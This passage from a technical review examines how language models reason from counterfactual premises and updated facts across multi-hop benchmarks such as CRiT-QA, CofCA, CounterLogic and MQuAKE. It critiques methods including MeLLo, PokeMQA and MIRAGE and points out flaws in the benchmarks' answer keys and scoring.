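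These near-chance scores are far from the single-fact results in Jeripity Venkata's test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted one contradicting sentence almost every time. Those models are newer, so the comparison is loose, but a general tendency to reject statements in the prompt seems unlikely to explain the scores here.

### Do the questions have right answers?

The Eiffel Tower question has a fairly clear answer because anything in a city is also in that city's country. Causal links do not always combine this way. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes her to duck, and ducking causes her to survive, yet few people would say that the boulder caused her survival. A model that answers "no" to a question built from two linked causes may therefore be reasoning correctly.

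The cactus question is worse. The expected answer is presumably yes, since rain produces deserts under the premise and cacti grow in deserts. But cacti grow there because they tolerate drought, and too much rain rots their roots. If rain produces deserts, either those deserts are wet, which wouldn't suit cacti, or deserts have changed in some other way that the premise leaves out. Someone could also answer yes without using the premise, because plants need water.

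If each premise reversed the right answer, a model that ignored every premise would be wrong nearly every time and score close to zero. A chance-level score, near 50%, fits a model that wavers between memory and prompt, which is how Yamin and colleagues describe GPT-4o's responses. It fits equally well a model that reasons sensibly about questions whose official answers are close to arbitrary. The result is therefore weak support for the claim in the early version's abstract that models often end up "exclusively using their parametric knowledge".

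The gain from fine-tuning is open to a similar doubt, because a model trained on 160 questions in the same format could learn that the researchers count a chain of causes as a cause. Its score would then rise even if it got no better at overriding what it remembers.

With irrelevant premises, the errors may go the other way. GPT-4o surely knows that heavy rain leads to flooding, so a direct-answer score of 65% is surprisingly low. The prompt's wording could partly explain it. The prompt asks whether, "given this statement", one event logically causes another, and a statement about fatty food implies nothing about rain, so a literal-minded reader could answer "no". Whether that is context-overfitting or a fair reading of an ambiguous question is partly a matter of taste.

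Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions and found little change in the overall accuracy of state-of-the-art models. Individual answers were much less stable, and even strings of made-up words could change them. Irrelevant premises can therefore cause errors that an average score doesn't show, because gains on other questions offset them.

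Logic problems avoid the difficulty with answer keys, because the conclusion either follows from the premises or does not. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* reports that 11 models lost 14% accuracy on average when the premises contradicted real-world knowledge. Prompting the models to flag possible conflicts before reasoning cut the gap to 7%. So contradiction interferes with reasoning even when the right answer is certain, though the drop is much smaller than a fall to chance. Yamin and colleagues' questions also require models to recall facts, whereas a logic problem states all its premises. The larger drop on their questions could come from the need to recall facts or from unclear answers, and nobody has separated the two.

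Another approach is to ask questions that have no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open questions, mostly from online forums and similar sites, and scored the explanation instead of the conclusion. Half of each score measures whether the response's own text supports the causal links extracted from it, and the other half measures how well the response meets a list of criteria, including faithfulness to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%.

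GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and model judges can also misjudge answers that involve false premises. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marking of 50 answers with human marking. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human markers and 0.90 between the human markers themselves. In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked an answer wrong for repeating this advice, although the task was to follow the passage.

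### A small model trained on artificial facts

In the second part of the study, Yamin and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on an artificial graph of facts. In this setup, they knew exactly what the model had learned, and every question had one right answer.

Each fact in the graph links an entity *e* to another entity, *f*(*e*, *r*), through a relation *r*. A two-hop question starts from *e*₁ and follows relation *r*₁ and then *r*₂, so its answer is *f*(*f*(*e*₁, *r*₁), *r*₂). After pretraining, the model answered more than 99% of held-out two-hop questions correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions with a false premise, which changed hop 1, hop 2 or neither.

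The entities in the graph have no meaning, so the three cases are easier to follow with real places. An example is the question "In which country is the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?"

| The premise changes | Example | Right answer | What the model must recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| Hop 2 | Paris is in Italy | Italy | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
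| Neither | Kyoto is in Brazil | France | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Paris is in France |

When the premise changes hop 2, the answer is always the last entity in the premise. Early in fine-tuning, the model just repeated that entity, which gave high accuracy on hop-2 questions without any recall. Repeating the last entity fails on the other two kinds of question, where it would produce "Rome" and "Brazil".

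The model never did well on irrelevant premises, although they made up a third of its training examples. According to the early version, accuracy on relevant premises became high, but the model learned to override its knowledge whether or not the premise was relevant, and changing the learning rate did not help. In the revised version, the text and graphs don't match, so it is less clear how hop-1 and hop-2 accuracy changed later in training.

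The table shows why irrelevant premises are so hard. Neither "Paris is in Italy" nor "Kyoto is in Brazil" mentions the tower, so a model can't tell which premise is relevant until it has worked out where the tower stands. It has to complete the first hop from memory and compare the result with the premise. That takes more work than copying, and the premise did matter in two thirds of the training examples.

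Fine-tuning can also make a network forget what it learned before, so the researchers ran two controls. In the early version, they fine-tuned the model on irrelevant premises only, and it became nearly perfect on them, so it had kept its facts and could handle the new question format. But a model can succeed here by ignoring every premise, so this control doesn't test selection. In the revised version, they trained the model to write out the intermediate entities and relations, with no false premises, and it reached 100%. Neither the format nor further training alone explains the failure.

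When the researchers added counterfactual examples for 20% of the links in the graph during pretraining, accuracy approached 100% on even the worst of the three kinds of question. Attaching a special marker to these examples made learning faster, but the model also reached high accuracy without one. So a transformer can learn selective override, at least for two hops on a small artificial graph, but adding the skill after pretraining proved difficult. According to the early version of the paper, the model also learned ordinary facts more slowly when its pretraining included counterfactual examples.

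Nobody knows whether this would work at the scale of a commercial model. In the graph, a premise changes exactly one link, but it is unclear which other facts would change under a real premise such as "rain causes deserts".

### Why the two settings show opposite errors

Yamin and colleagues report that the commercial models did worst when a premise contradicted their memory, while the small model relied too much on the premise. They suggest that commercial models probably receive a lot of training for factual accuracy, which could bias them towards memorized facts. The small model had no such training. The researchers did not test this explanation.

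The two settings also differ in simpler ways. Every question in the small model's fine-tuning came with a premise, usually a relevant one, so following the premise usually led to the right answer. The small model's task also involved lookups, while the other involved causal judgements. Results from Llama 3.1 8B give some support to the idea that the fine-tuning matters. They resembled GPT-4o's, except that fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy on irrelevant premises, much as it failed to teach the small model to disregard them.

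### How instruction tuning can weaken reliance on the prompt

There is better evidence that instruction tuning can pull a model back towards its memory. Instruction tuning turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it on example instructions and responses. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that it makes a model pay more attention to the prompt, as one would expect, but only at first.

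Researchers tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public datasets, and tested them throughout with prompts that contradicted what the models had already learned. When asked about passages describing made-up world events, Llama 2 7B initially gave the passage's answer about 40% of the time. This rose to almost 90% early in tuning and then gradually fell, while the model's average score on standard benchmarks kept improving. Success also rose, from 40% to 70%, and then declined on tasks that changed the endings of famous quotations, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

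The decline almost disappeared when the researchers removed the quarter of training examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context. It remained when they kept only training examples that came with a context. It also remained when they removed examples that mentioned countries or their capitals and then tested the model on capitals, so the model wasn't just memorising the tested facts.

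Their explanation depends on the difference between two kinds of example. If the context says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the context to tell which instrument Emmy played, but if it says the same of Einstein, the model can answer from memory. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them directs its attention to the context. Once it handles those well, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, where using memory reduces the error further.

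Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. Its input is a context *c*, a subject *s* and a relation *r*, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The scores it gives to possible answers are

*z* = *σ*꜀*v*(*c*) + *σ*ₛ*v*(*s*) + *σ*ᵣ*v*(*r*),

where each *σ* is the attention paid to one part of the input and each *v* is that part's contribution to the scores. When the context contradicts memory, *v*(*c*) favours the supplied answer and *v*(*s*) the remembered one, so the outcome depends on the balance of attention. Let *M* be the probability of the supplied answer divided by the combined probability of both answers. Under their assumptions, *M* is higher after the first training step than either before it or after the second. The proof covers two steps in a very simple network. It shows that the rise and fall can come from the mix of training data alone, but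 not that this is the whole cause in a large model.

The remedies they tried had limited effects. They added false-context examples equal to 10% of one dataset, which helped on altered biographies that resembled the new examples but not on the quotations. The added examples also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, from 76% to 62%. Training on false premises caused a similar problem in Yamin and colleagues' small model, which learned to follow such premises but not when to disregard them.

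Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, focus more on what the training data lacks. They found that instruction-tuned models lose some of their ability to use information from the user when the prompt has the chat format. Few instructions in the three datasets they examined depended on a context, and they suspect that models learn from this to give the user's text less weight. Goyal and colleagues may be describing the same shortage. They saw a decline even when every example had a context, but an example can include a context without depending on it, as the one about Einstein does. Wang, Bai and colleagues improved performance on context-dependent tasks by adding an indicator to the examples that depended on context, similar to the marker in Yamin and colleagues' pretraining.

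None of this directly explains the failures in multi-step reasoning. Goyal and colleagues measured single answers and only suggest that the effect would extend to questions that need several steps. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. Models from 2026 almost always adopt a single false sentence, which suggests that later training has largely overcome the effect in simple cases.

### The direction of the error depends on the task

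The contrast between commercial models that rely on memory and a small model that relies on the prompt is also too simple, because GPT-5.2 made both errors. Sun and colleagues held the facts constant and varied the task and the type of conflict. In the January 2026 version of their paper, a contradicting passage lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy both when it was told to use only the passage and when it was told to use only memory. In the memory task, it was better at disregarding implausible false passages, scoring 71.8% with them and 33.7% with plausible ones.

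This may matter for Yamin and colleagues' premises, many of which are deliberately absurd. A model that gives less weight to absurd claims will resist "rain causes deserts" more than news of a change of prime minister. Absurd premises would make such a model look worse at using updates than it is, though also better at resisting nonsense.

Sun and colleagues also tried to change how much the models relied on the passage. When they added an explanation of the contradiction, models did better on tasks that called for the passage and worse on tasks that called for memory. Repeating the passage to about the same length instead also helped on the passage tasks, and it hurt performance on the memory tasks less. Either change may be useful when the whole answer should come from the passage.

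Answering a question with one changed premise requires both the prompt and memory. Sun and colleagues include a task that requires both sources, but the model only has to report the two competing answers side by side, without using one as a step towards the other. *CRiT-QA* (2026) replaces every fact in the chain, along with its supporting evidence, so that the model can find each hop in the text.

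## Documents in which the whole chain of facts has been changed

JungMin Yun, JuneHyoung Kwon and YoungBin Kim presented *CRiT-QA* in May 2026. Every answer along the chain is fictional, and the model only has to follow the chain through the documents in the prompt.

### One question, rewritten documents

The questions come from MuSiQue, an older set of multi-hop questions that also lists the sub-questions behind each one, their answers and the supporting paragraphs. Each question keeps its wording, but a language model changes the rest in three steps. It first turns the sub-questions into a chain of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then replaces every object with a fictional one, and uses the new name wherever the original object was the subject of a later hop. Finally, it rewrites the supporting paragraphs to fit the new chain, adjusting the grammar and flow as well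 as the names.

The researchers also add false trails, chains of the same form that lead to a wrong answer. A question with *N* hops gets *N* trails, each of which leaves the correct chain at a different hop. A false answer has the same type as the true one (both are people, for example), but the relation is different. Each new false fact gets its own short paragraph.

As an illustration, take the question "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" The fictional names below are not from the dataset.

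| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | Orion Pictures distributed *UHF* | Mike Medavoy co-founded Orion Pictures |
| Changed facts | Halvern Pictures distributed *UHF* | Tessa Orlund founded Halvern Pictures |
| False trail from hop 1 | Brackwell Studios rented cameras to the makers of *UHF* | Owen Tarrick sold Brackwell Studios |
| False trail from hop 2 | (as in the changed facts) | Colin Dray managed Halvern Pictures |

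The right answer is now Tessa Orlund. A model can't find it by picking the only person in the text, because Tarrick and Dray also appear there. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, had already used plausible chains with wrong endings to test for such shortcuts. They found that language models avoid some of the multi-hop reasoning, though in subtler ways than earlier systems did.

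### Changed facts cost more than false trails

The researchers told every model to answer only from the passages. They then tested two models with the changes added one at a time. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it has the same wording as the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Passages in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
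|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.08 | 73.99 | 34.96 | 47.36 |
| Changed facts | 50.86 | 62.02 | 24.77 | 31.18 |
| Changed facts and false trails | 47.74 | 57.33 | 19.30 | 25.20 |
| None | 0.00 | 1.74 | 0.00 | 1.27 |

Changing the facts lowered exact match by 8 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, and adding the false trails lowered it by another 3 and 5 points, respectively. The zeros in the last row only confirm that a model can't guess a fictional name.

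The main results give Gemini 44.27 on the full test, not 47.74, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The higher score can't come from the same run, because Gemini's scores for two-, three- and four-hop questions are all below 47.74. It may come from a second run or a different set of questions. Gemini seems to lose 3.1 points to the false trails based on the higher score, but would lose 6.6 based on the lower one, so their effect on Gemini is uncertain. Qwen's score is the same in both places.

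These are the exact-match scores for all ten models, the newest of which date from 2025:

| Model | MuSiQue, original passages | CRiT-QA, all | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 24.74 | 16.94 | 20.88 | 15.53 | 7.41 |
| Longchat-13B-16k | 18.54 | 11.14 | 13.84 | 10.13 | 5.93 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.51 | 18.55 | 22.08 | 15.13 | 14.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.96 | 19.30 | 22.80 | 16.97 | 12.84 |
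| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.68 | 30.93 | 34.80 | 30.13 | 20.49 |
| GPT-4o | 47.66 | 39.59 | 43.84 | 36.71 | 31.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.56 | 38.30 | 40.56 | 38.29 | 31.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.08 | 44.27 | 44.89 | 45.13 | 40.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.37 | 30.02 | 32.16 | 29.87 | 23.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.86 | 40.25 | 43.52 | 39.74 | 31.11 |

Whether open models are more vulnerable, as the researchers believe, depends on how the loss is measured. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most points (18 and 17), while LLaMA-3-8B lost 8. Qwen2.5-7B lost the largest share of its original score, 45%.

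### Longer chains

Every model did worst on four-hop questions. LLaMA-3-8B scored almost two thirds lower on these than on two-hop questions, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a little over a quarter lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed. Its fall from 45.13% on three-hop questions to 40.74% on four-hop questions could be chance, since these percentages are consistent with sets of roughly 760 and 405 questions.

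Longer questions also come with more false text, so the decline may not be due to the length of the chain. If the trails share no facts, a two-hop question has three false paragraphs and two true ones, while a four-hop question has ten false and four true. The false paragraphs are also harder to ignore than the pooled facts in TRACK, because every trail starts from a name in the correct chain. Separating the effects of length and false text would require scores by number of hops without the trails, which the researchers don't report.

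There are also no scores by number of hops for the original passages. Four-hop questions may be harder even when the facts are unchanged.

### How much of the loss comes from conflict

The researchers attribute the loss from changed facts to the difficulty of overriding memorized knowledge. However, only part of each chain contradicts a model's training. A model may have learned that Orion distributed *UHF*, so the first changed fact in the example is a real conflict. It can't have learned who founded Halvern Pictures, because the company doesn't exist. Conflict therefore arises mainly at hops that start from a real name in the question, and a longer chain doesn't necessarily contain more conflict.

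A model could also skip the chain and recall the original answer, Mike Medavoy. The share of wrong answers that match the original ones would be the most direct evidence of conflict, but the researchers don't report it.

Some of the drop in score may occur because the model can no longer rely on memory for help. MuSiQue dates from 2021, and many of its facts are on Wikipedia. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which Llama-3.3-70B scored above 26% F1 on MuSiQue without any documents. A model given the original passages can fill in a missed hop from memory, but not once the names are fictional. Its score would then fall even if it never used a remembered fact in place of a supplied one.

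Gu and colleagues tested the effect of fictional names alone. They built two versions of the same collection of documents, one with real names and one with fictional names, in which Geoffrey Hinton, for example, becomes Caleb Ardent. They also renamed the people and places in the questions, so the fictional version doesn't contradict what the models learned in training. Without documents, six models had an F1 score of about 20 on the real version and near zero on the fictional one. When the prompt contained the two to four documents needed to answer the question, plus enough others to make ten, the models did at least as well with the fictional names as with the real ones.

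Unfamiliar names therefore need not hurt performance when the right documents are in the prompt. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names can even hurt it, because what a model remembers about them distracts it from the text. The order in which they made the documents may also matter. They wrote the fictional documents first and derived the real ones from them, so any damage from the conversion would affect the version with real names, rather than the fictional version as in CRiT-QA.

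### What rewriting does to a passage

The best evidence of such damage comes from an earlier test, CofCA. To build it, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 300 Wikipedia passages, had a language model replace the names, noun phrases and other key words, and then had the text translated into Chinese and back. Unlike CRiT-QA, CofCA has new questions to fit the new passages. Each passage has one two-hop, one three-hop and one four-hop question, for a total of 900 questions and 2,700 sub-questions. People checked the grammar and searched online to confirm that the new facts didn't already exist.

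GPT-4 answered 53.1% of the two-hop questions correctly by exact match, compared with 69.9% of a sample from HotpotQA, a standard set based on Wikipedia. These are different questions about different passages, so the gap could have many causes. A smaller experiment with another 300 HotpotQA passages is more useful. It used two-hop questions throughout and tested the models after each stage of rewriting:

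| Model | Original passages | After replacement | After replacement and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.35 | 71.55 | 68.18 |
| GPT-4 | 71.35 | 65.62 | 63.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.58 | 60.74 | 57.94 |

GPT-4 loses 8 points in total here, half the gap in the main comparison. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of the six models tested by 2 to 3 points each, although it isn't meant to change any facts. The replacement stage can also change wording as well as facts. In one example, a sentence about a director's debut in 2006 becomes "He commenced his helming genesis in 2007".

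Other passages no longer make sense once rewritten, including one that a careful human reader would also have trouble with. The original describes an Indian radio station that started in 2001 and reached Hyderabad in 2006. In the rewritten version, an African station started in 2002 but "first launched" in one of its cities in 2008, and it reached a place called "Hindu" in 2007.

CofCA also contains little conflict in the sense used here. The rewriting changes the subject of a passage as well as the facts about it, so Elliott Lester, an English director, becomes Marvin Kellaway. Models learned nothing about Kellaway in training that the passage could contradict. Even so, GPT-4 and o1-preview lost 8 and 10 points, about as much as Gemini and Qwen lost when CRiT-QA's facts changed. The two tests used different models and questions, but losses this large can evidently occur with very little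 conflict.

CRiT-QA's passages may be better written, since the model that rewrote them was told to keep them coherent. But the researchers don't describe any human check, and they acknowledge that the generated text may contain stylistic quirks that models could use as shortcuts.

Strict marking is a weaker explanation for the lower scores. Exact match rejects some good answers. In CofCA, the reference answer for the African station's launch date is "2002", so GPT-4's "4 August 2002" counts as wrong. But this affects the original passages as well, and in CRiT-QA the changed facts lowered F1 by more than they lowered exact match. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo mark the answers by meaning, the gap between GPT-4's scores on HotpotQA and on CofCA's two-hop questions stayed at about 17 points.

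CofCA's sub-questions provide something that CRiT-QA's final answers do not, a measure of hop-wise accuracy. The results for two-hop questions were:

| Result | o1-preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-answers and the final answer right | 45.2% | 36.3% | 13.3% |
| Final answer right, at least one sub-answer wrong | 8.9% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Both sub-answers right, final answer wrong | 9.8% | 12.3% | 9.3% |

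More than half of GPT-3.5's correct final answers came with a wrong sub-answer. Exact match inflates this share because it also counts a date in the wrong format as a wrong sub-answer. The share was much lower for the two stronger models. The last row is closer to the failure this report is about, because the model could answer each part separately but not the whole question.

### Reasoning from false premises in logic

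Logic problems avoid most of these difficulties because their premises are short. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* introduces CounterLogic, a test built from nested groups such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. In this example, "all cats are felines" is true and "some cats are not felines" is false. The test combines such statements into 1,800 problems using nine rules of logic. Half of the arguments are valid. Separately, half agree with real-world knowledge and half contradict it.

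One pair of problems shows how knowledge can interfere with reasoning. The first problem states that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. It also states that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles. The second problem swaps "cars" and "vehicles", so it follows that some vehicles are not cars. The logic is identical, but a small DeepSeek model accepted only the second conclusion, which is also true in reality.

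The 14-point average loss mentioned earlier covers 11 models, all from 2024 or early 2025, and six datasets, but the results vary widely. On valid arguments, the gap between content that agrees with real-world knowledge and content that contradicts it averages 27 points for a set of syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) but only about 4 points for CounterLogic. For four of the six datasets, the researchers used language models to decide which conclusions contradicted real-world knowledge, so those gaps are less reliable.

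The gap also varies by model. On the syllogisms, Qwen-2.5-7B accepted 87.9% of the valid arguments when the conclusion was plausible and 28.0% when it was not. GPT-4o accepted 97.4% and 76.1%. For o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, both figures were 89.7%.

On CounterLogic, the researchers report gaps of over 30 points for two rules that involve negation, such as "*p* or *q*; not *p*; therefore *q*". If those figures are right, the gaps for the other seven rules must average slightly below zero for the overall gap to be 4 points. This doesn't fit the researchers' description of the failure as universal.

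Adding steps to an argument made little difference to accuracy. This differs from the CRiT-QA result, but here the added steps were always true and came without false trails. Longer chains are apparently not much harder for models when nothing else changes.

A further test separates the effect of conflict from that of unfamiliarity. When the researchers replaced the words in the syllogisms with random strings (such as "nsjf" for "cat"), the models scored lower than with plausible content but higher than with content that contradicted their knowledge. So knowledge helps when it agrees with the logic and hurts when it doesn't. Comparing true and false content, as CRiT-QA does, combines the two effects and overstates the harm from conflict alone.

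As a remedy, the same study first asked models whether the conclusion was true, then whether it followed from the premises. This helped some models when the two questions came in separate turns, but not when both were in one prompt. On the syllogisms, GPT-4o's score rose from 86.8% to 99.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 95.5% to 84.1%.

In short arguments, conflict between logic and plausibility now barely affects the accuracy of stronger models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. One concludes that whales walk, from the premises that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals. The difference in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and plausibility agree and those where they disagree was 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.4 for Gemini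 2.5 Pro.

The measured bias was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but much of that is probably not due to belief. The model accepted only 16% of all valid arguments. Half of the test uses nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues count the conclusions of those arguments as implausible. A model that nearly always answers "incorrect" will therefore appear strongly biased by this measure, regardless of its factual knowledge.

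Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.4 points when a syllogism's logic and plausibility disagreed, and 8.2 points when CRiT-QA's facts were changed. A general difficulty with false statements is therefore unlikely to explain most of the larger loss. CRiT-QA also requires the model to find each fact in a rewritten paragraph and to produce an answer rather than judge one, so poor rewriting and the loss of help from memory can lower the score more.

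## Looking up updated facts one step at a time

CRiT-QA gives a model every document it needs. A retrieval system has to find its facts first, which is hard when the question doesn't name the bridge entities.

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemFail* with four memory systems for AI agents. They stored chains of two to four invented habits, such as "Whenever I sip morning espresso I call my mom", and asked where each chain ended, mentioning only the first habit. Most failures occurred because the search did not return the whole chain. GPT-5-mini, which answered the questions, rarely went wrong when it had all the facts. Running the memory systems on stronger models mostly didn't help.

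One remedy is to split the question and search for each part separately, as MeLLo does.

### How MeLLo works

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced MeLLo together with a set of multi-hop questions about changed facts, which a later section describes. MeLLo leaves the model's weights alone. It stores each changed fact as a sentence, and a search model called Contriever turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A prompt with a few worked examples then leads the language model through a loop:

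1. The model writes the next sub-question.
2. It gives a tentative answer from memory.
3. Contriever fetches the stored fact closest in meaning to the sub-question.
4. The model judges whether this fact contradicts its tentative answer.
5. If it does, the model takes its answer from the fact. Otherwise it keeps its own.
6. The model uses the result to write the next sub-question, or gives the final answer if no hops remain.

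Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where basketball was created, and the store holds two counterfactual facts, one for each hop:

| Step | Hop 1 | Hop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | In which country was basketball created? | What is the capital of Spain? |
| Tentative answer | The United States | Madrid |
| Closest stored fact | Basketball was created in Spain | The capital of Spain is Valencia |
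| Contradiction? | Yes | Yes |
| Revised answer | Spain | Valencia |

The model can't write the correct second sub-question until it has revised its first answer. If it misses the first contradiction, its second sub-question will be about the capital of the United States, and the stored fact about Spain won't apply.

The search also returns a stored fact for every sub-question, even when none is relevant. If only the basketball fact were in the store, Contriever would return it again for the question about Spain's capital. The model would then have to determine that this fact doesn't contradict "Madrid".

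Both the search and the model make mistakes. As the store grew, the share of cases in which MeLLo fetched every fact it needed fell from 88.1% to 59.7%. When it fetched them all, the final answer was right 73.1% of the time. If that rate was the same at every store size, the model's own errors were more common than failed searches with the smallest store (about 24% of cases against 12%), but less common with the largest (about 16% against 40%).

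### Right answers from the wrong steps

In *PokeMQA*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that MeLLo often reached the right answer without following its procedure. One question asked for the head of state of the band Buckcherry's home country. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct correctly wrote that the band is from the United States. The search then returned a fact meant for the next step, that the US head of state is Joe Biden. The model found no contradiction, gave "Joe Biden" as the answer to the question about the country, and stopped.

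They therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if the model's list of intermediate answers exactly matches the expected chain. On questions about real updates, LLaMA-2-7B with MeLLo scored 97.7% for final answers but 0.21% hop-wise. The store held only the fact that had changed for each question, so the search was almost certain to find it, and copying the name from that fact was probably often enough to get the final answer right. With all 96 updates in the store, accuracy on final answers dropped to 62.58%.

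Hop-wise accuracy can also be too strict. In the Buckcherry example, the model had both facts it needed but put the right name in the wrong slot, so a score of 0.21% doesn't mean the model almost never connected two facts.

### What PokeMQA changed

Gu and colleagues thought MeLLo's prompt gave the model too many tasks at once. In PokeMQA, the model still splits the question and answers the parts, but two small trained classifiers decide whether a stored fact applies. The first quickly discards most of the store by comparing the meaning of the sub-question with that of each fact. If several facts remain, the second processes each one together with the sub-question and picks the most likely match. The chosen fact goes into the prompt, and the model uses it to answer. If no fact passes, the model answers from what it learned in training.

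The model therefore no longer gives a tentative answer before it sees the update. This alone may help, since all five models in Jeripity Venkata's test followed a contradicting sentence less often after they had answered from memory. The PokeMQA experiments don't isolate this effect.

PokeMQA also looks up the question's main name in Wikidata and adds a short description, such as "Messi, a human", to help the model write the first sub-question. With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and every changed fact in the store, hop-wise accuracy was 29.9% without the description or the second classifier. Adding either one raised it to about 34%, and adding both raised it to 39.8%.

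### The 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Xu, Hao and colleagues, in *MIRAGE*, compared these methods with their own. They used 3,000 MQuAKE cases with counterfactual facts. These are the percentages for LLaMA-2-7B, a model from July 2023:

| Method | One case stored, final answer | One case stored, hop-wise | All cases stored, final answer | All cases stored, hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 33.57 | 9.9 | 17.33 | 9.91 |
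| PokeMQA | 44.13 | 30.6 | 32.83 | 23.87 |
| MIRAGE | 49.72 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 26.44 |

The papers call the first setting "1 edited", but it means one case, which can have up to four changed facts.

The rows for MeLLo and PokeMQA match those in the PokeMQA paper, apart from a difference of a hundredth of a point, so they appear to be the 2023 results rather than new runs. Xu and colleagues also define hop-wise accuracy differently, as the share of single hops the model gets right. That measure would normally give higher scores than final-answer accuracy, because a model can get some hops right in a question it fails. Their hop-wise scores are lower, so they probably used the stricter definition.

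MeLLo's accuracy on final answers halves when the store grows, but its hop-wise accuracy, which also requires every intermediate step to be right, doesn't change. The drop therefore comes from right answers with a wrong intermediate step, which fall from about 24% of cases to 7%. When the store holds only the facts for one question, any fact the search returns is likely to be useful and may contain the answer. A search of a full store is less likely to return such a fact by chance.

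The full store also exposes a fault in the test. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of the 3,000 cases, a fact stored for another case makes the expected answer wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, found the same number. They also found both Nintendo and Fiat listed as the Ford Mustang's new maker. Because of the 998 wrong expected answers, a system that used every stored fact correctly would score only about 67%.

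Zhong and colleagues also found 672 cases in which every wording of the question leaves out part of the chain. For example, "Which religion does Albert Mohler follow?" should have been about the religion of Mohler's employer. The faults hid differences between methods. When the facts of 1,000 cases were stored, Vicuna-7B with MeLLo scored 14.4% on the original questions and 14.6% on the repaired ones. The score for GWalk, the researchers' own method, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%.

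### NEXUS: known, conflicting and new facts

MQuAKE's counterfactual cases only replace existing facts. Xu and colleagues built a second test, NEXUS, which also includes facts that the model can't have learned. They sort each hop into one of three types:

| Type of hop | Can the model recall an answer? | What the supplied fact does |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Agrees with it |
| Conflicting | Yes | Contradicts it |
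| New | No | Provides the only answer |

A question counts as new if it has at least one new hop. Otherwise, it counts as conflicting if it has at least one conflicting hop. NEXUS has 2,639 conflicting questions on subjects such as finance and sport, and 461 new questions about invented countries. One of these countries is Fyldros, whose capital is Nolvar.

This distinction is useful, but NEXUS doesn't separate the types cleanly. The researchers led a chain to an invented country by changing the hop before it, so a "new" question usually contains a conflict as well. The types also depend on what a particular model knows, so a fact that contradicts GPT-4o's training may be new to LLaMA-2-7B. All four models in the study nevertheless got the same 3,100 questions.

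The published proportions are also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues report that about a fifth of all hops are new. Questions average 2.5 hops, so the 461 new questions would need more than three new hops each to reach that share, but normally only the last hop of a new question is new.

### MIRAGE's routing rule

For each hop, MIRAGE fetches evidence and the model answers with that evidence in view. The same model then judges whether the answer is "Related" or "Unrelated" to the sub-question. A related answer stands. If the verdict is "Unrelated", another prompt asks the model whether the answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence, *p*. The routing rule is then:

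- If *p* ≥ 0.5, keep the model's own answer.
- If *p* < 0.5, answer again from the retrieved text.

Xu and colleagues call the high-confidence branch the conflict case. They argue that a model is confident about what it learned in training, even if that is outdated, and unsure about anything new. In support, they measured an average confidence of 0.77 on conflicting data and 0.24 on new data.

But the rule doesn't follow from this, because a model can be confident about an outdated fact, and an updating method should then replace its answer. In the paper's own example, the store lists Canada as part of Europe, and the question is which continent Celine Dion's country belongs to. The expected answer is Europe. Under the rule, a model that is sure Canada is in North America would keep that answer and get the question wrong.

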